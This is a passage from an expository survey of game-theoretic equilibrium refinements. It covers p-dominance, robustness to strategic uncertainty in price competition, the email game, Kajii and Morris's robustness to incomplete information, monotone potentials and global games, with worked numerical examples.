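*p-Dominance and Belief Potential* (Shin, Rob and Morris, 1995) introduced p-dominance, which measures how large the mistakes may be. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's action is a best reply whenever that player gives probability at least p to the others playing their parts, however the remaining probability is divided. *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information* (Kajii and Morris, 1995) allows a separate threshold for each player. Every Nash equilibrium meets the condition when the thresholds are 1, while a threshold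 of 0 requires the player's action to be a best reply to every belief. A player with a lower threshold can tolerate more mistakes by others.

The definition covers infinitely many beliefs, but we need to check only the worst one for each alternative action. Suppose that player i considers switching from the equilibrium action to an alternative a. Let L(a) be the loss from switching if the others play their parts, and let g(a) be the largest gain from switching against any other combination of their actions. Expected payoffs are averages, so the worst belief puts all the remaining probability on the combination where the gain is largest. If the others play their parts with probability q, staying is at least as good when

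qL(a) ≥ (1 − q)g(a), or q ≥ g(a)/(g(a) + L(a)).

If a can never yield a gain, it imposes no condition. Player i's threshold is therefore

pᵢ = the largest value of g(a)/(g(a) + L(a)) among the alternatives that can yield a gain, or 0 if there are none.

In a two-by-two game, a player's threshold is one minus the highest probability of the opponent deviating at which the player's equilibrium strategy is still a best response. At (Up, Left) in the two-by-two example, Column loses 1 by switching if Row plays Up and gains 2 if Row deviates. Left therefore remains a best response as long as Row deviates with probability at most 1/3, so Column's threshold is 2/3.

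| Equilibrium | Row's threshold | Column's threshold | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Up, Left) | 1/6 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| (Down, Right) | 5/6 | 1/3 | 7/6 |

An equilibrium's two thresholds therefore sum to less than one exactly when its tolerable doubts sum to more than one, which makes it risk-dominant.

A finite game has at most one strict equilibrium at which the players' thresholds sum to less than 1. Any two strict equilibria differ in the actions of at least two players. Suppose that, for one of these players, switching to the other equilibrium's action lowers the player's payoff by r at the first equilibrium and by r′ at the second. The player's threshold is at least r′/(r + r′) at the first and at least r/(r + r′) at the second, because the others might be playing the other equilibrium. The player's two thresholds therefore add up to at least 1. Since there are at least two such players,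 the sums at the two equilibria add up to at least 2, so they cannot both be below 1. Kajii and Morris use the same sum to study players' doubts about each other's payoffs.

### More than two actions

When players have more than two actions, the thresholds can still be used without the pairwise comparisons of equilibria or the tracing procedure that risk dominance needs. *A unified approach to p-dominance and its generalizations in games* (Barthel, Hoffmann and Sabarwal, 2021) discusses a symmetric game with three strict equilibria. Each number below is the payoff to a player who chooses the row's action when the other player chooses the column's.

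| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| **C** | 0 | 5 | 8 |

If both players choose C, each gets 8, the highest payoff in the game. But a player who switches to B loses only 1 if the other sticks to C and gains 5 if the other plays A, so the threshold at (C, C) is 5/6. At (A, A) it is 7/8, because switching to B would lose 1 or gain as much as 7. At (B, B) the only tempting alternatives are A, which could gain 1 or lose 7, and C, which could gain 1 or lose 2. The threshold there is the larger of 1/8 and 1/3, so (B, B) tolerates far more mistakes than the other two equilibria. It also has the largest margin, 1 compared with 0.5 for each of the others.

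Barthel and colleagues also have a shortcut for games where a player's gain from choosing a higher action always rises, or always falls, as the others choose higher ones. In these games, they only need to check two beliefs. One puts all the remaining probability on the others' highest actions, and the other puts it all on their lowest. This works even when the actions form a continuum.

Many games have no p-dominant equilibrium when p is low. In the three-action game where risk dominance forms a cycle, the thresholds are 0.8 at A, 0.6 at B and 0.75 at C, so none of them is p-dominant at p = 1/2. We can still rank equilibria by their largest threshold across players, where lower is better, which puts B first in this game. This ranking has a winner, possibly tied, whenever the game has a pure equilibrium.

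In the three-by-three example, the thresholds and the margin select different equilibria. Both players have a threshold of 4/9 at (a, a) and 5/9 at (b, b), so (a, a) tolerates more mistakes, although its margin is a sixteenth of that of (b, b). Action c lowers the margin of (a, a) but does not affect the threshold, because c never gives the second player more than a does.

Adding exact copies of an action doesn't change the thresholds either. If Column can sign in black or blue ink, changing colour never yields a gain, so the thresholds at (Down, Right) stay at 5/6 and 1/3. Adding an action equivalent to choosing Right 99 per cent of the time and Left 1 per cent also leaves them unchanged. Compared with switching to Left, switching to this action divides both Column's loss and possible gain by a hundred, and 0.01/(0.01 + 0.02) is still 1/3. The thresholds don't depend on the players' units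 either, because changing a player's units scales that player's losses and gains by the same factor.

The drawback is that a player may count as tolerating every mistake while having no reason to keep playing the equilibrium action. If players' actions don't affect their own payoffs, all four cells of a two-by-two game have thresholds of 0, the best possible, and margins of 0, the worst possible. Oyama (2023), in *Robustness to Incomplete Information*, gives a strict version of p-dominance that excludes such cases by requiring the equilibrium action to be the only best reply whenever the probability that the other players play theirs is above the threshold.

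Adding an absurd action of the kind that troubled Myerson can also change the thresholds. Suppose Row has a third action in the two-by-two example, Bottom, which always gives Row −1 and gives Column 98 for Right and 0 for Left. Row would never choose Bottom on purpose, but Column's possible gain from leaving (Up, Left) is now 98 instead of 2. Column's threshold therefore rises from 2/3 to 98/99, and (Down, Right) now tolerates more mistakes than (Up, Left). Deleting strictly dominated actions before calculating the thresholds fixes this case. Among the remaining actions, p-dominance still assumes the worst about what a player does by mistake, whereas proper equilibrium assumes that players avoid their worst mistakes.

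### From thresholds to a rate of mistakes

In a two-player game, an equilibrium survives any mistakes as long as each player makes them with probability at most 1 minus the larger threshold. In the two-by-two example, (Up, Left) survives mistakes with probability up to 1/3, and (Down, Right) only up to 1/6.

This comparison always favours the risk-dominant equilibrium in two-by-two games. If the thresholds at one equilibrium are p and q, those at the other are 1 − p and 1 − q. The first equilibrium has the smaller maximum exactly when p + q is less than one.

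With n players, the others all have to play their parts. If each of them makes a mistake independently with probability ε, they all do so with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹. Let p be the largest threshold of any player. The equilibrium is sure to survive if (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹ ≥ p, or

ε ≤ 1 − p^(1/(n − 1)).

With a threshold of 2/3, each player can err up to 33 per cent of the time in a two-player game, 18 per cent with three players and 4.4 per cent with ten.

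This guarantee can be much too cautious, because the threshold allows for everyone erring in the most damaging way at once, which is rare when mistakes are independent. In the earlier game, taking a risk yields 1 if everyone takes it and 0 otherwise, while playing safe always yields x. The threshold is x when everyone takes the risk and 1 − x when everyone plays safe. With x = 0.4, the risky equilibrium has the lower threshold, however many players there are.

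But independent mistakes affect the two equilibria very differently. One player's mistake is enough to make the risk fail, so with ten players the risky equilibrium survives only if each errs less than 9.7 per cent of the time. Players have reason to leave the safe one only if all nine others are likely enough to take the risk by mistake, so it survives mistakes up to 90 per cent of the time. In general, the risky equilibrium survives a higher rate of mistakes than the safe one only if x is below (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹. This threshold is 0.5 with two players, 0.25 with three and about 0.002 with ten, which is much stricter than any of the earlier criteria set for this game.

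Requiring the thresholds to sum to less than one gives another answer. At the risky equilibrium the sum is nx, so x must be below 1/n, the same condition that van Damme and Carlsson derived from slight uncertainty about payoffs. At the safe equilibrium the sum is n(1 − x), so x must be above 1 − 1/n. When x lies between these values, as 0.4 does with ten players, neither equilibrium meets the requirement.

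### When nobody can be sure of the exact action

The proof that strict equilibria survive small mistakes assumes that the other players almost always choose exactly the expected action. That is reasonable when they choose between two buttons, but not when a competitor can choose any price. *Robustness to Strategic Uncertainty* (Andersson, Argenton and Weibull, 2010) proposes a test for games where each action is a number on a continuous scale.

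Player i believes that player j will choose sⱼ + t·ε, where sⱼ is j's actual choice, ε is random noise with a smooth distribution, such as the normal or the exponential, and t measures the uncertainty. A combination of actions is robust to strategic uncertainty if, for some distribution of the noise, it is the limit, as t shrinks to zero, of combinations in which everyone chooses a best reply to these beliefs. It is strictly robust if this holds for all allowed distributions. The players are unsure of each other but make no mistakes. In finite games this difference doesn't matter, because Selten showed that a similar test based on beliefs accepts exactly the trembling-hand perfect equilibria.

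If payoffs are continuous, every strategy profile that passes the test is a Nash equilibrium. If payoffs can jump, even strict equilibria may fail. In one of the paper's examples, two players each choose a number between 0 and 1. Each gets 2 if the numbers match, and otherwise gets 1 minus their own number. Every matching pair is a strict equilibrium, and a player who deviates from it loses at least 1. But a player who is even slightly uncertain about the other's number assigns probability zero to an exact match and so does best by choosing 0, which means that only (0, 0) passes.

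Comparing thresholds selects the same pair when the players can choose only multiples of 0.01. Every matching pair is then trembling-hand perfect, but the threshold rises from just under one half when both choose 0 to two thirds when both choose 1.

### Price competition

The main application of the test is to firms that sell the same product. They set their prices at the same time, and customers buy from the cheapest. Firms tied for the lowest price share the customers equally, and each firm must serve everyone who comes to it. If each extra unit costs more to produce than the last, there is a range of prices where it is an equilibrium for every firm to charge the same price.

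In the paper's example with two firms, customers buy 1 − p units at price p, and producing q units costs a firm 0.2q². Every common price from 1/11 (about 0.09) to 3/13 (about 0.23) is an equilibrium. The table gives a firm's profit at three of these prices when it shares the market and when it has to serve the whole market alone.

| Common price | Profit from sharing | Profit from serving everyone | Smallest deviation loss |
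|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0045 | −0.072 | 0.0045 |
| 1/6 | 0.035 | 0 | 0.035 |
| 0.20 | 0.048 | 0.032 | 0.016 |

A firm that is slightly unsure of its rival's price assigns no probability to an exact tie, so it expects either to serve the whole market or to sell nothing. At a price of 0.10, serving everyone would mean a loss, so the firm raises its price to make that less likely. At 0.20, serving everyone would be profitable, so it cuts its price to make that more likely. These incentives balance only at 1/6, where serving everyone yields zero profit. Andersson and colleagues proved that the only price that passes is the one at which a single firm would break even. They also proved that this price passes for every distribution they allow and does not depend on the number of firms.

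In this example, 1/6 is also the maximally robust price. A firm that raises its price loses its share of the profit, while a firm that undercuts its rival very slightly gets the profit from serving everyone. Below 1/6, raising the price is the less costly deviation, and its cost grows as the common price rises. Above 1/6, undercutting is less costly, and its cost shrinks as the common price rises. The smallest deviation loss is therefore largest at 1/6, where the margin is about 0.017. Unlike in continuous games, the margin does not vanish, because profit jumps as soon as the two prices differ.

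Andersson and colleagues cite experiments by Klaus Abbink and Jordi Brandts in which this break-even price was the most common market price when three or four firms competed, although pairs of firms often colluded on a higher one.

If every unit costs the same to produce, the only equilibrium is for both firms to charge exactly that cost. This price is weakly dominated, because it can never yield a profit and a slightly higher price might, so trembling-hand perfection would rule it out in a finite game. It passes the test here because a slightly uncertain firm charges a little more than cost, and the excess shrinks to zero along with the uncertainty.

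The test gives a less definite answer in a bargaining game where two players each demand a share of a pie and get nothing if the demands add up to more than the whole. Every division of the pie is an equilibrium, and which one survives depends on how uncertain the players are relative to each other, even as their uncertainty shrinks to zero. If they are equally uncertain about each other, the test selects an equal split. Otherwise, the less uncertain player gets the larger share.

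## Which equilibria survive players' doubts about each other's payoffs?

A player may be unsure of the other players' payoffs, or of what they believe about the player's own payoffs. This differs from being unsure of their actions, since a firm can know exactly what its rival wants without knowing the rival's price. An equilibrium that survives every kind of small mistake can still fail to survive doubts about payoffs or beliefs.

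Kajii and Morris call an equilibrium robust to incomplete information if every game whose payoffs are almost certainly those of the original game has an equilibrium with nearly the same behaviour.

### Games that are almost certainly the same

In a game of incomplete information, each player has a type, which determines what the player knows about the payoffs and believes about the other players' types. Chance draws the types from a probability distribution that all the players know, called a common prior.

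For a finite game and a small number ε, a nearby game has the same players and actions, and with probability at least 1 − ε, all players have normal types. A player with a normal type knows that their own payoffs are those of the original game. Other types can have any payoffs. Normal types can differ in their beliefs about the other players, and there can be infinitely many normal types.

In an equilibrium of the nearby game, each type chooses an action or a mixture of actions. Averaging over the types gives a probability for each combination of actions. The original equilibrium passes the test if, for every δ above zero, we can choose ε small enough that every nearby game has an equilibrium whose probabilities are all within δ of the original ones. A nearby game may also have other equilibria in which players behave quite differently.

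### The email game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that how players act can depend heavily on what they know about each other's knowledge. We can adapt the idea to the risky-or-safe game, where taking the risk is a best reply only if the other player takes it with probability at least 2/3.

Call the players Ann and Bob. With probability ε, Ann has unusual payoffs and gets 10 for playing safe, whatever Bob does. Otherwise she has the usual payoffs, and her computer automatically sends a message to Bob's. Bob's computer confirms the message, Ann's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message gets lost with probability ε, and a loss ends the exchange. Ann and Bob each see only how many messages their own computer has sent.

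1. If Ann's computer has sent no messages, she has the unusual payoffs and plays safe.
2. If Bob's computer has sent none, either Ann has the unusual payoffs, which had probability ε, or her first message got lost, which had probability (1 − ε)ε. The unusual payoffs are slightly more likely, so Bob expects Ann to play safe with probability above one half. He therefore plays safe too.
3. If Ann's computer has sent one message, either that message got lost or Bob's reply did. It is slightly more likely that her message got lost, in which case Bob's computer has sent none and he plays safe. So Ann plays safe, although she knows that her payoffs are the usual ones.
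4. If Bob's computer has sent one message, the same reasoning applies to him, and so on for every number of messages.

Ann and Bob both play safe no matter how many messages get through. If ε is one in a thousand, the computers send about a thousand messages on average. After twenty messages, Ann knows that Bob knows that Ann knows, and so on for many layers, that her payoffs are the usual ones. But the payoffs are never common knowledge, which would require infinitely many layers.

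The usual payoffs apply with probability 1 − ε, and both players always know their own. Yet the only equilibrium is for both always to play safe, so taking the risk together is not robust to incomplete information. (In Rubinstein's story, the game in which no message is sent is not rare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* gives it a probability of 0.51.)

### Why a positive margin does not help

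The equilibrium in which both players take the risk has a margin of 0.5. But Ann's rare type gets 10 for playing safe instead of the usual 3 or 2, a payoff error much larger than that margin.

If every type's payoffs were within 0.5 of the original ones, it would still be an equilibrium for every type to take the risk, because a player certain that the other would take the risk would have no reason to play safe. Kajii and Morris note that their results would be quite different if the rare types' payoffs also had to be close to the original ones.

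The margin limits only the size of an error, while Kajii and Morris allow errors of any size but limit how often they occur. A large error can matter even when it is very unlikely, because it gives the rare type of player it affects a reason to leave the equilibrium. Anyone who suspects they are facing that type then has a reason to leave too, and so does anyone who suspects they are facing someone with that suspicion.

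### When doubt cannot spread

Doubt spreads only if it is strong enough at each step to change what a player does. The p-dominance thresholds measure how strong that is. Kajii and Morris proved that an equilibrium is robust to incomplete information if the players' thresholds add up to less than one.

The proof uses common p-belief, an idea from Dov Monderer and Dov Samet. Each player i has a probability threshold pᵢ. An event is common p-belief if every player i gives it probability at least pᵢ, every player i gives probability at least pᵢ to everyone doing so, and so on without end. The proof applies this idea to the event that everyone has a normal type.

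1. **Remove the types with too much doubt.** Start with all the normal types. Remove any type of player i that gives probability less than pᵢ to the other players' types all being in the set. Then repeat with the smaller set until nothing more needs to go. The types that remain are those for which it is common p-belief that everyone is normal.
2. **Let the remaining types play the equilibrium.** Fix their actions and let all the other types find an equilibrium among themselves, which a fixed-point theorem guarantees. Each remaining type gives probability at least pᵢ to the others playing their parts, so its own equilibrium action is a best reply. Together, these strategies form an equilibrium of the nearby game.
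3. **Show that most types remain.** If the thresholds add up to less than one, the probability that everyone's type remains is at least

1 − ε · (1 − smallest pᵢ)/(1 − sum of the pᵢ).

This approaches 1 as ε shrinks, whatever the types believe.

We can see where the bound comes from in the two-by-two example, where the thresholds at (Up, Left) are 1/6 for Row and 2/3 for Column. We remove a Column type only if it assigns probability below 2/3 to Row's type being in the set, so for that type the probability still inside the set is at most twice the probability already outside. Removing Column types therefore excludes at most twice as much additional probability as we had already excluded. By the same reasoning, removing Row types excludes at most a fifth as much.

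In the worst case, Row's rare types have probability ε. We then exclude a further 2ε because of Column's doubts, then 0.4ε because of Row's, then 0.8ε because of Column's, and so on. The total is 5ε, as in the formula. If the rare types have a probability of 1 per cent, then in some equilibrium the players choose (Up, Left) at least 95 per cent of the time.

At (Down, Right), the thresholds are 5/6 and 1/3, so the factors are 5 and 1/2. Their product is 2.5, so the excluded probability can grow from round to round until no types remain. With two players, the product of the factors is below one exactly when the thresholds add up to less than one.

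The common prior is essential. Kajii and Morris give an example in which two players have different priors. Both are almost certain that an event will occur, but it is never common p-belief, even when p is very low.

### The answer for two-by-two games

Kajii and Morris found exactly one equilibrium that is robust to incomplete information in almost every two-by-two game.

If the game has two strict equilibria, the one that survives these doubts is the risk-dominant one, because its thresholds add up to less than one. In the two-by-two example this is (Up, Left), although (Down, Right) has the larger margin.

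To show that (Down, Right) fails, we need a nearby game in which Up and Left spread to every type. In this game, each player's types are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and chance makes one player's number exactly one higher than the other's. Row's type 0 always chooses Up, Column's type 0 always chooses Left, and both are rare. Lower pairs of numbers are slightly more likely than higher ones. Column has the higher number with probability 3/4 and Row with probability 1/4. Equal chances, as in the email game, would not be enough, because Column chooses Left only if the probability of Up is at least 2/3.

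A Column type with any higher number assigns probability slightly above 3/4 to Row's number being one lower, and a Row type with any higher number assigns probability slightly above 1/4 to Column's number being one lower. Column will play Left if the probability of Up is at least 2/3, and Row will play Up if the probability of Left is at least 1/6, so Up and Left spread from type 0 to type 1, then to type 2, and so on. The sum of the thresholds matters because the probabilities 3/4 and 1/4 have to add up to one.

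If the game has just one pure equilibrium, that equilibrium passes. One player has an action that is best whatever the other does, so that player's threshold is zero and the other's is below one.

If there is no pure equilibrium, as in matching pennies, the mixed one passes, although its margin is zero. Kajii and Morris work through a nearby game in which a rare type of one player always shows heads. In its only equilibrium, no type randomises, but the four combinations of heads and tails occur in turn as we move through the types. Each combination has an overall probability close to 1/4, and the test depends only on these overall probabilities.

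The exception is a tie between equilibria, as in the game of the two drivers who only want to keep to the same side of the road. A rare type who always keeps to one side, left or right, can lead every type to keep to that side, so no equilibrium of this game is robust to incomplete information.

### A game where the only equilibrium fails

With three players, even a strict equilibrium that is the game's only equilibrium can fail to survive doubts about payoffs. In Kajii and Morris's cyclic matching pennies game, each player chooses heads, tails or safe, and each has one rival. Player 1's rival is player 3, player 2's is player 1, and player 3's is player 2. A player who chooses heads or tails wants the rival to choose the other side of the coin. The table shows a player's payoffs.

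| | Rival plays heads | Rival plays tails | Rival plays safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Tails** | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| **Safe** | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

If everyone plays safe, a player who switches alone loses 1/4, so this is a strict equilibrium with a margin of 1/8.

It is also the only equilibrium. Suppose that player 1 sometimes shows heads but never tails. Then player 2 never shows heads, so player 3 never shows tails, so player 1 never shows heads, which is a contradiction. Suppose instead that player 1 sometimes shows each side. Heads and tails must then give player 1 the same expected payoff, so player 3 must show them equally often. But then both give an expected payoff of 0, and player 1 would rather play safe and get 1/4. Player 1 therefore always plays safe, and by symmetry so do the others.

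In the nearby game, chance draws a state from 0, 1, 2 and so on, where each number is slightly less likely than the one before. The players cannot see the exact number, only which of these groups it belongs to:

- Player 1 sees {0, 1, 2}, {3, 4, 5} and so on.
- Player 2 sees {0}, {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and so on.
- Player 3 sees {0, 1}, {2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7} and so on.

All types have the original payoffs except two rare ones. Player 2 always does best by playing tails after seeing {0}, and player 3 always does best by playing heads after seeing {0, 1}. These two types occur only in states 0 and 1, whose combined probability we can make as small as we like.

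When player 1 sees {0, 1, 2}, they know that player 3 shows heads in states 0 and 1, which together have a probability of at least 2/3. Tails therefore gives player 1 at least 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, which is more than the 1/4 from playing safe, and heads gives less than zero. So player 1 shows tails. When player 2 sees {1, 2, 3}, they know that player 1 shows tails in states 1 and 2, so they show heads. When player 3 sees {2, 3, 4}, they know that player 2 shows heads in states 2 and 3, so they show tails. The same argument then applies to player 1 at {3, 4, 5}, and so on indefinitely.

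| State | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | Tails | Tails | Tails | Heads | Heads | Heads | Tails |
| **Player 2** | Tails | Heads | Heads | Heads | Tails | Tails | Tails |
| **Player 3** | Heads | Heads | Tails | Tails | Tails | Heads | Heads |

Nobody ever plays safe, however unlikely the rare types are. The game has no other equilibrium, so it has none that is robust to incomplete information.

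The players even get higher payoffs this way. As the rare types become less likely, the average payoff approaches 1/3, because each player differs from the rival two thirds of the time.

Each player's threshold for playing safe is 3/4, so they add up to 9/4, far too much for the positive theorem to apply. (Kajii and Morris give the threshold as 4/5, which is higher than necessary.) At every step, the best action beats playing safe by at least 1/12, so the argument still works if we change all the payoffs slightly.

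### How demanding is the test?

Every strict equilibrium would count as robust if we first limited the number of types in the nearby games and then let the rare types' probability shrink to zero. Kajii and Morris reply that we should compare that probability with the number of types. In a game with a million types, doubt can still spread widely even if the rare ones have a probability of only a few in a million.

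Every strict equilibrium would also pass if the players' types were independent. Bob's doubts matter in the email game because he learns something about Ann from a missing message. If types were independent, he could learn nothing about her type from his own.

Independence also separates these doubts from mistakes. *Refinements and higher-order beliefs* (Kajii and Morris, 2020) replaces mistakes with rare types committed to one action. If the types are independent and every combination of committed types is possible, an equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect exactly when it is the limit of equilibria in at least one sequence of such games. Requiring an equilibrium to survive every sequence with independent types amounts to requiring it to survive all small mistakes.

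A more practical objection is that people don't reason through twenty layers of knowledge. Rubinstein and others argued that players may ignore such subtleties and act as if the payoffs were common knowledge. Kajii and Morris answered that if the payoffs have not been publicly announced, a sensible player with limited reasoning ability might look for an action that is right whatever the details of everyone's beliefs. This would favour an equilibrium that passes the test, but cyclic matching pennies has no such equilibrium.

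They did not intend the test as a new refinement. An equilibrium that fails it may still be reasonable, but to predict whether people will play it, we need to know more about what they believe.

### Correlated equilibria and potential functions

The threshold condition is sufficient for robustness but not necessary. The equilibrium of matching pennies, for example, is robust for a different reason, which involves correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator randomly draws a combination of actions and privately recommends to each player their own action, and no player can expect to gain by disobeying. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the recommendations are independent.

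Any equilibrium of a nearby game is almost a correlated equilibrium of the original one, because the players' types can coordinate their actions as a mediator would. Kajii and Morris show that no player could gain more than ε times the range of the payoffs by disobeying this mediator. As ε shrinks, the behaviour approaches a correlated equilibrium. If the game has only one correlated equilibrium, that equilibrium is robust to incomplete information. Cyclic matching pennies has at least two correlated equilibria. In one, everyone plays safe, and the pattern in the table leads to another.

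A stronger test requires every equilibrium of every nearby game to stay close to the original equilibrium. Einy, Haimanko and Lagziel (2019) showed in *Strong Robustness to Incomplete Information and the Uniqueness of a Correlated Equilibrium* that, under some continuity conditions on payoffs, an equilibrium can pass this test only if it is the game's unique correlated equilibrium.

Takashi Ui gave another condition in 2001, proving that an equilibrium is robust to incomplete information if it alone maximises the game's potential function. Oyama (2015) notes that this result covers nearby games in which the rare types are committed to one action. Pram later showed that this restriction is unnecessary if players in the nearby game may correlate their actions.

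Ui's theorem covers some games that the earlier threshold theorem does not. In one such game, each of n players chooses between a safe payoff of x and a risk that pays 1 if everyone takes it and 0 otherwise. A potential function for this game equals 0 if everyone plays safe, −kx if k players take the risk but not all do, and 1 − nx if all do. If x is above 1/n, everyone playing safe is the only maximiser, so Ui's theorem applies. With ten players and x = 0.4, for example, the threshold theorem does not apply because the thresholds at this equilibrium add up to 6.

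In the three-by-three example, (a, a) meets both conditions and is the only equilibrium robust to incomplete information. The maximally robust equilibrium, (b, b), is therefore not robust in this sense.

Many games have no exact potential function, so Morris and Ui introduced a looser version in 2005, called a monotone potential. In a game with two actions per player, we choose a candidate equilibrium and look for a function that reaches its highest value only there. We may rescale each player's payoffs. When a player switches away from the candidate action, the change in the function must be at least as large as the change in that player's rescaled payoff, counting a fall as a negative change.

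The two-by-two example has no exact potential, but if we triple Column's payoffs, this function is a monotone potential for (Up, Left):

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 10 | 7 |
| **Down** | 0 | 9 |

The function's changes match the players' payoff changes except when Row plays Down and Column switches from Left to Right. In that case, the function rises by 9 and Column's tripled payoff by 6.

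No such function exists for (Down, Right). Suppose we multiply Column's payoffs by w. If Row leaves first and Column follows, the function must change by at least −2 + w. If Column leaves first, it must change by at least −2w + 10. Both lower bounds must be negative for (Down, Right) to have the highest value, but this is impossible because w would have to be both below 2 and above 5.

Morris and Ui proved that an equilibrium with a monotone potential is robust to incomplete information if either the game or the potential is supermodular. A game is supermodular if a player's gain from choosing a higher action never falls when the others choose higher actions. For instance, taking a risk that needs everyone's support becomes more attractive as more people take it.

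### An exact answer when everyone has two actions

*Generalized Belief Operator and Robustness in Binary-Action Supermodular Games* (Oyama and Takahashi, 2020) proves the converse for almost all supermodular games with two actions per player. In these games, an equilibrium is robust to incomplete information if and only if it has a monotone potential.

Suppose that the equilibrium where everyone plays action 0 has no monotone potential. Then some players can switch to action 1 one after another, in a random order, without any of them expecting to lose by switching. Each player knows how the order is drawn but not their own place in it, and assumes that only the players before them have switched. Oyama (2023), in *Robustness in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, derives this from the duality of linear inequalities, which implies that exactly one of the two exists, the monotone potential or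 such a random order.

Oyama and Takahashi turn the random order into a nearby game. A whole number is drawn at random, with each number slightly less likely than the one before, and each player learns only the sum of that number and their place in the order. Players with the lowest sums are rare types who always leave. A player with any other sum can't tell whether it comes from a higher number and an earlier place or a lower number and a later place. If all types with lower sums leave, this player expects to gain by leaving too. So, working up from the lowest sums, every type leaves.

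In the n-player game where the risk succeeds only if everyone takes it, suppose that all the players start by taking the risk and then drop out one at a time in a uniformly random order. The first to drop out loses 1 − x, and each later player gains x by dropping out, because the risk has already failed. A player who does not know their place in the order expects to gain x − 1/n. So if x is above 1/n, the equilibrium in which everyone takes the risk is not robust to incomplete information.

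The order in which players leave can also matter. Suppose three players each choose 0 or 1, and each has a leader. Player 1 follows player 3, player 2 follows player 1, and player 3 follows player 2. If the other two choose the same action, a player gets 2 for matching them and 0 otherwise. If the other two disagree, a player gets 1 for matching their leader and 0 otherwise. Everyone choosing 0 and everyone choosing 1 are both strict equilibria with a margin of 1.

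Suppose everyone starts at 0 and the players leave in the order 1, 2, 3 or 2, 3, 1 or 3, 1, 2, with equal probability. The first player to leave loses 2, the second gains 1 because their leader has just left, and the last gains 2. Each player gains 1/3 on average, so everyone choosing 0 fails the test. By the same argument, everyone choosing 1 fails too. This game therefore has two strict equilibria but none that is robust to incomplete information.

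The 2020 theorem excludes some games with ties. *Robustness in Binary-Action Supermodular Games Revisited* (Oyama and Takahashi, 2024) extends it to all supermodular games with two actions per player, but only for equilibria in which everyone chooses the lower action or everyone chooses the higher one. The theorem can fail for other equilibria. In the paper's three-player counterexample, the third player always gets a payoff of 0. The equilibrium in which the first two players choose 0 and the third chooses 1 is robust to incomplete information but has no monotone potential.

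These complications disappear if normal types' payoffs can also differ slightly from the original ones. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2023) define a stricter test in which, with high probability, every player expects their payoffs to be close to the original ones. In every supermodular game with two actions per player, an equilibrium passes this test exactly when it has a monotone potential that meets the condition for all players, including those who could never gain by leaving the equilibrium.

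Some equilibria with a margin of zero also fail the stricter test. For example, if no player can affect their own payoff, every combination of actions is robust to incomplete information, but none passes the stricter test. It is still an open question whether the exact results extend to games with more than two actions.

### Global games

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme studied a different kind of doubt in 1993. In a global game, the payoffs depend on an unknown number that each player observes with a small error. The number must sometimes be so high or so low that one action is best whatever the others do, but no player needs to have a rare type with strange payoffs.

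Two players each choose between a safe action that pays x and a risky action that pays 1 if both choose it. The payoff x is equally likely to take any value in a range from below 0 to above 1, and each player sees it with a small error.

1. A player who sees a value well above 1 plays safe, and one who sees a value well below 0 takes the risk.
2. A player who sees a value just below 1 thinks that the other is about equally likely to have seen a higher value or a lower one. If players with higher values play safe, the risk succeeds with a probability of at most about one half. Playing safe pays nearly 1, so this player plays safe.
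3. The argument repeats at slightly lower values, as long as playing safe pays more than one half.
4. Starting from values below 0, the same argument shows that players take the risk as long as playing safe pays less than one half.

The arguments meet at x = one half, so as the errors shrink, players take the risk if x is below one half and play safe if it is above. This is the risk-dominant choice, and Carlsson and van Damme proved that players make it in two-by-two games generally.

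This can happen even when the risky equilibrium has a positive margin. If x is 0.7, taking the risk together has a margin of 0.15, but players would play safe even if their errors were never larger than 0.001. Each knows that x is close to 0.7, but the chain of suspicions about what the other saw extends to values at which playing safe is best whatever the other player does.

With n players whose errors are independent and identically distributed, a player at the cutoff has probability 1/n of having seen the highest value, which is the only case in which all the others take the risk. The cutoff is therefore 1/n, the same value at which the potential's maximum switches from one equilibrium to the other.

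In larger games, the equilibrium selected can depend on how the errors are distributed, even when the errors are tiny. For example, we can add a bonus for choosing 1, possibly negative, to the game with three players who each follow a leader. Each player observes the bonus with a small error. Because the game treats the players alike, they can all use the same cutoff and choose 1 when they see a value above it. A player who sees a value exactly at the cutoff is equally likely to have seen the highest, middle or lowest of the three values.

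If the player saw the highest value, both others choose 0, and choosing 1 loses 2. If the player saw the lowest, both others choose 1, and choosing 1 gains 2. If the player saw the middle value, the gain from choosing 1 depends on who saw the highest. If the errors always put the players in the order 1, 2, 3 or 2, 3, 1 or 3, 1, 2, from highest to lowest, the middle player's leader saw the highest value, so choosing 1 gains 1. The average gain without the bonus is then 1/3, so the cutoff is a bonus of −1/3. If the errors put the players in the reverse order, the leader saw the lowest value, so choosing 1 loses the middle player 1, and the cutoff is 1/3. When the true bonus is zero, everyone therefore chooses 1 with the first kind of error and 0 with the second.

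Oyama and Takahashi use errors of this kind to connect the two approaches. In almost every supermodular game with two actions per player, they show that global games select the same equilibrium for every distribution of errors exactly when that equilibrium is robust to incomplete information. (One half of this result comes from Christian Basteck, Tijmen Daniëls and Frank Heinemann.)

### When the original game already has doubt in it

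So far the original game has had known payoffs. *Incomplete Information Robustness* (Morris and Ui, 2026) extends the test to original games that already include some uncertainty about payoffs. Its first example has two players, two actions and two equally likely states. In one state, both players get 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. In the other, both get 1 if they choose different actions and 0 otherwise. Neither player knows the state, so each gets 1/2 on average from every combination of actions, and every pair of strategies is an equilibrium.

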